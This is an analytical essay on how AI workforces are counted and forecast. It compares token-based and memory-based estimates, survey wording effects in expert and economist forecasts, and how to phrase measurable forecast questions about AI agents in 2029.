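Tom Davidson chose a high human rate out of caution. *Counting AGIs* describes the rate in Davidson's GPT-4 calculation, 10 tokens a second, as "a reasonable over-estimate" of what one person writes, thinks and says. A high rate lowers the estimated number of AI workers, so critics can't blame a large estimate on the rate. But 10 tokens a second is only 18% above the thinking speed that Epoch AI uses, whereas GPT-5 later needed 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person on METR's software tasks. An error in the number of tokens an AI needs per task could therefore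 outweigh Davidson's margin many times over.

A low estimate is also cautious only for some purposes. It is cautious in an argument that AI companies will have enormous workforces, because a higher true number would strengthen the argument. For an official deciding how many safety inspectors to train, an underestimate is riskier than an overestimate, because it could leave too few inspectors.

Epoch AI chose its anchors partly for the data behind them. It argued that comparing GPT-5's output with the words people speak or write would miss most of what a worker does, since people think far more than they speak or write. It also used METR's tasks, because they come with human times and it could estimate how many tokens GPT-5 needed for them. Both reasons are sensible, but METR's tasks are mostly about software, so choosing the best available data also made the comparison mostly about software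 work.

Epoch AI then blended the two anchors because it didn't know how many human tokens one GPT-5 token was worth. Averaging works well when two methods measure the same thing with separate errors, but these methods disagree because one assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth one human token and the other measures its worth on software tasks. The blend gives a suitably wide range, but its median of 7 million doesn't describe any particular kind of work. Separate figures for software and translation would have been more useful.

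Other forecasters choose a unit that fits their model. In most of the computing forecast for *AI 2027*, Dean measures chips by their processing performance, which matters most for training. For the section on AI researchers, Dean switches to memory bandwidth, because that limits how many agents a chip can run. Epoch AI found that capacity for running agents has grown much faster than computing capacity, so the switch is justified.

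Epoch AI made a similar switch between its 2025 estimate of digital workers, which it based on tokens, and its 2026 estimate of agents, which it based on memory. The first estimate, 7 million, covers one company's human equivalents in 2025, while the second, 30 to 170 million, covers the agents that three years of the world's chip shipments could run. Readers could easily mistake the difference between the two for growth.

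Cash and Will Taylor wanted *Counting AGIs* to produce a number that people could understand. They also had in mind an "AI coldsnap", in which AI reaches human level and then stops improving for years, perhaps because governments pause development or a war over Taiwan cuts off the supply of chips. The number of AIs would then largely determine how much society changed, and a conversion into human workers would stay accurate for years. So far, AI has kept improving, so forecasters have to redo the conversion with every new model.

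The economist Tom Cunningham would rather forecast economic outcomes directly. In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025), he complains that many people have published forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, but few have predicted what it will do to wages, employment or the price of land. He compares the situation to early 2020, when governments deciding whether to announce a lockdown needed a clear idea of what would happen without one.

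Cunningham's favourite measure is the growth of cost-efficiency at the technological frontier, as shown by figures such as the number of transistors on a chip, corn yield per acre and how far software can compress a file. Many such figures have improved steadily for decades, and he expects them to improve faster once AI becomes useful. He prefers them because they are unambiguous, matter to the economy and should change before employment does. They are a good early sign of whether AI is speeding up invention. But they capture little of the effect of AI that answers customers or prepares tax returns, and good weather can also raise corn yields.

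### How wording changes the answer

The best-known evidence that wording affects AI forecasts comes from a survey in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals when machines would overtake people at work. They put the question in two ways and assigned it at random:

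- Some researchers gave dates for when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047.
- Others gave dates for when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. For comparison, the date for tasks had moved by 13 years since the previous survey in 2022, a period in which both ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

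*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains the gap by saying that full automation also requires companies to deploy the technology. But both groups in the survey were told to "think feasibility, not adoption". Some researchers may have ignored the instruction, but the definitions themselves don't account for the difference.

Grace and colleagues don't claim to know the cause, but they point out two other differences between the questions. The occupations group first had to consider particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and name a job that machines would be among the last to take over, and thinking about difficult cases may have pushed their dates back. Only the tasks group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The first explanation seems more likely, because researchers would have to expect very serious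 disruption to add 69 years to their forecasts.

The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. Half of each group gave the year by which automation would have a given chance of happening, and the other half gave the chance that it would happen by a given year. Researchers who gave chances tended to expect automation later.

These dates are now mainly of historical interest, because the researchers chose them when GPT-4 was the best model available. In July 2025, Katja Grace said in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) that the results of a 2024 round "should be out soon", but in April 2026 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated the earlier survey as the most recent large one. The 2024 round could show whether the gap survived another year of progress in AI.

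In forecasts that count AI workers, "tasks worth 10 million accountants' time" and "the jobs of 10 million accountants" may bring very different things to mind. A forecaster who asks experts about one shouldn't report the answer as if it were about the other.

The same problem can arise after the experts have answered. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey, what share of them would say in 2030 that AI had matched each of three scenarios. The average answer for the fastest scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objected to this, and the institute corrected its report. The share of votes a scenario is expected to get can differ greatly from its chance of winning. Someone who is sure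 that the fastest scenario will lose a vote by 23% to 77% would give it a 23% share but almost no chance of winning.

### What economists expect from fast AI progress

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute separated forecasts of AI's abilities from forecasts of its economic effects. Ezra Karger, Otto Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average.

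Participants considered three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030:

- Slow progress: AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- Moderate progress: AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- Rapid progress: AI outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer-service staff, completes years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

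An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today. Karger and colleagues also reminded participants that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation or practical difficulties might delay its use.

On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Since then, METR has found that the best models can finish some software tasks that take a person a week. That is well short of finishing almost all five-day freelance jobs, but it makes the slow scenario look less likely than 39%.

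The table gives the economists' median forecasts for the United States in 2030. The growth rates are averages over five years.

| Outcome | Recent figure | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Growth in output per hour of work | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 55.5% | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |
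| Share of electricity used by AI | 1% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% |

Without assuming any scenario, the economists expected growth of 2.5% a year. This was higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, but close to the recent average. Under the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth to reach 3.5% by 2050, while the median AI expert expected 5.3%. The economists also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by then, and Karger and colleagues attribute the loss of about 10 million of these workers to AI.

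None of the outcomes Karger and colleagues describe is a number of AI workers or agents, though the electricity question comes closest. The United States uses about 4,100 terawatt-hours a year, and 7.4% of that would be an average of 35 gigawatts. At the 180 to 940 watts per agent calculated earlier for top models, that could run between 37 million and 190 million agents. Training would use some of the electricity, and later chips should need less per agent. But the economists' forecasts are compatible with tens of millions of agents alongside growth of only 3.3%.

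The economists' most common explanation was that new technology takes a long time to spread. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to affect productivity. Others mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, or shortages of chips and power. In October 2025, Cunningham had noticed the same combination on the forecasting site Metaculus, where people expected rapid progress in AI but little change in the economy.

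### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

Cunningham argued in another 2025 essay that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about its economic effects. Karger and colleagues tested this by working out where the spread in the economists' growth forecasts came from. For 2030, they divided it as follows:

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
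| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the effects of AI was about 50 times as large as disagreement about its progress. Most economists were also very unsure of their own forecasts, and this contributed more to the total uncertainty than either kind of disagreement.

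The ratio of 50 is probably too high. For this calculation, Karger and colleagues combined the slow and moderate scenarios, so a disagreement between economists over whether progress would be slow or moderate would look like a disagreement about economics. Based on the economists' own probabilities, this would account for only about one or two of the 16 points, because the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 percentage points apart.

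The rapid scenario raises a harder problem because it has no upper limit. One economist could imagine AI that barely qualifies while another imagines AI far beyond that, and they would expect different growth even if they agreed completely about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was small. Participants who departed from the descriptions usually assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

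If they are right, economists could agree on the number of AI workers in 2030 and still disagree about growth almost as much as before. Consistent with this, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario a higher chance than the participants in this study had, but made nearly the same economic forecasts.

### Anchoring and the unit effect

Psychologists use "anchoring" to mean that people who have just seen a number tend to give estimates closer to it, even if it has nothing to do with the question. Forecasters use "anchors" differently, to mean human rates. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe an experiment with a wheel of fortune they rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated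 the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

Karger and colleagues suspect that anchoring affected their results, because the survey prominently displayed past figures for growth and employment. Staying close to those figures isn't necessarily a mistake, since past growth is good evidence about future growth, unlike the random number from a wheel spin in an anchoring experiment. To measure the effect, they would have had to hide the figures from a random half of the participants, but they showed them to everyone.

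The unit effect makes a difference seem larger when it is given in smaller units. For example, the gap between a seven-year and a nine-year warranty can seem much larger when the warranties are described as 84 and 108 months. In *How to Make a 29% Increase Look Bigger* (2011), Mario Pandelaere, Barbara Briers and Christophe Lembregts showed that this can change people's choices. In one experiment, people were more likely to pick a healthy snack when the labels gave the energy content in kilojoules instead of kilocalories. A kilocalorie is about 4.2 kilojoules, so the difference between the numbers on the labels was more than four times as large. The effect disappeared when the researchers reminded people that the same information could be given in other units.

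Forecasters can measure AI labour in many units. Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers are also 9.8 million full-time equivalents, or 392 million hours of work a week. If the unit effect applies here, a doubling would seem more dramatic in weekly hours (392 million to 784 million) than in workers (7 million to 14 million). Giving the figure in two units might prevent this, as the reminder did with the snacks.

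Published tests of either effect on counts of AI workers are hard to find. The closest is a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute survey on the risk of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. The median estimate was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing the odds of some rare events. The post about the institute's expert panel cites this 750,000-fold difference as evidence that wording matters. The survey changed both the unit and the numbers people saw beforehand, so it can't show how much each contributed. People also find very small probabilities unusually hard to judge, so the effect on estimates of AI workers would probably be much smaller.

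The effect of the unit on forecasts would be easy to test directly. Researchers could tell one random group that OpenAI had hardware for 400,000 digital workers and another that it had hardware for 300 million, the two ends of Epoch AI's range, and ask both to forecast growth. Some difference would be reasonable, because the two figures imply different amounts of labour. To isolate the effect of the unit, researchers could give two more groups the same estimate, one in workers and the other in hours of work a week.

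### One forecast, three questions

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict how much AI agents will do for American employers by the end of 2029. The question could take any of these forms:

- Human equivalents: In the fourth quarter of 2029, how many full-time professionals would US employers have needed to do the work that AI agents did for them?
- Agents in use: In the fourth quarter of 2029, how many AI agents will be working for US employers at an average moment?
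- Economic outcome: By what percentage will output per hour in US businesses outside farming grow between the fourth quarters of 2027 and 2029?

| | Who could measure it | What people could game | Could it be settled by 31 March 2030? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human equivalents | Independent auditors with access to AI companies' records | The choice of jobs, professionals and standard | Only if the auditors and their method are fixed in advance |
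| Agents in use | AI companies and cloud providers | Idle sessions and unnecessary helpers | Only if the companies agree to publish |
| Economic outcome | The Bureau of Labor Statistics | Very little, apart from the choice of dates | Yes, unless publication is late |

Auditors could settle the question about human equivalents by drawing 1,000 agent jobs at random and paying professionals to redo them. From the time the professionals took, they would subtract the time employees spent checking the agents' work. They would then scale the result up to all jobs and divide by the 520 hours a full-time employee works in a quarter. If the jobs took three hours each at $100 an hour, the test would cost an affordable $300,000.

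The result could still be unreliable, because a few very long jobs might account for most of the work. If 1% of jobs would take a person 500 hours, the sample would contain about ten of them, and those ten could add up to more hours than the other 990 combined. The auditors would also need a rule for work that no employer would have paid a person to do. If they counted it, an AI company could raise the number by having its agents write reports that nobody wanted.

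To count agents in use, companies would divide the quarter's total agent-hours by the 2,208 hours in the quarter. A total of 22 billion agent-hours would mean about 10 million agents in use. The question would need to exclude time agents spend waiting for a person.

Access to the records is the bigger obstacle. Lee (2026), in *Position*, a paper on predicting AI's effects on labour, notes that many records of AI use are proprietary, inconsistent or mixed in with other computer systems. Companies can also run downloaded models on their own machines without reporting anything. Even a perfect count of agents wouldn't show how people use AI in their work, which Lee says often matters more than how many systems exist.

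The question about output per hour is by far the easiest to settle, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the figure every quarter. It revises its figures later, so the question should specify the first ones it publishes. Lee warns that official labour statistics often rely on surveys that fewer people now answer, but no AI company can easily change those statistics. The person writing the question has more influence over the result, because output per hour often jumps when a recession ends, and starting the period just before such a jump could make AI look more productive than it is.

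The figure also doesn't show what caused the growth. Output per hour could rise because of agents, new factories or the closure of inefficient firms. One solution is to combine two of the questions, as Karger and colleagues did with their scenarios. Forecasters would predict growth in output per hour twice, once assuming fewer than 10 million agents are in use and once assuming at least 50 million. The gap between their answers would show how much growth they expect from agents, though the actual outcome could test at most one of the forecasts.

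The date a forecast is about needs as much thought as its unit. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate on questions about 2025, probably because their expectations for that year were similar. A question about 2029 is more useful if the two groups give clearly different answers, and a forecaster can check that without waiting for the result.
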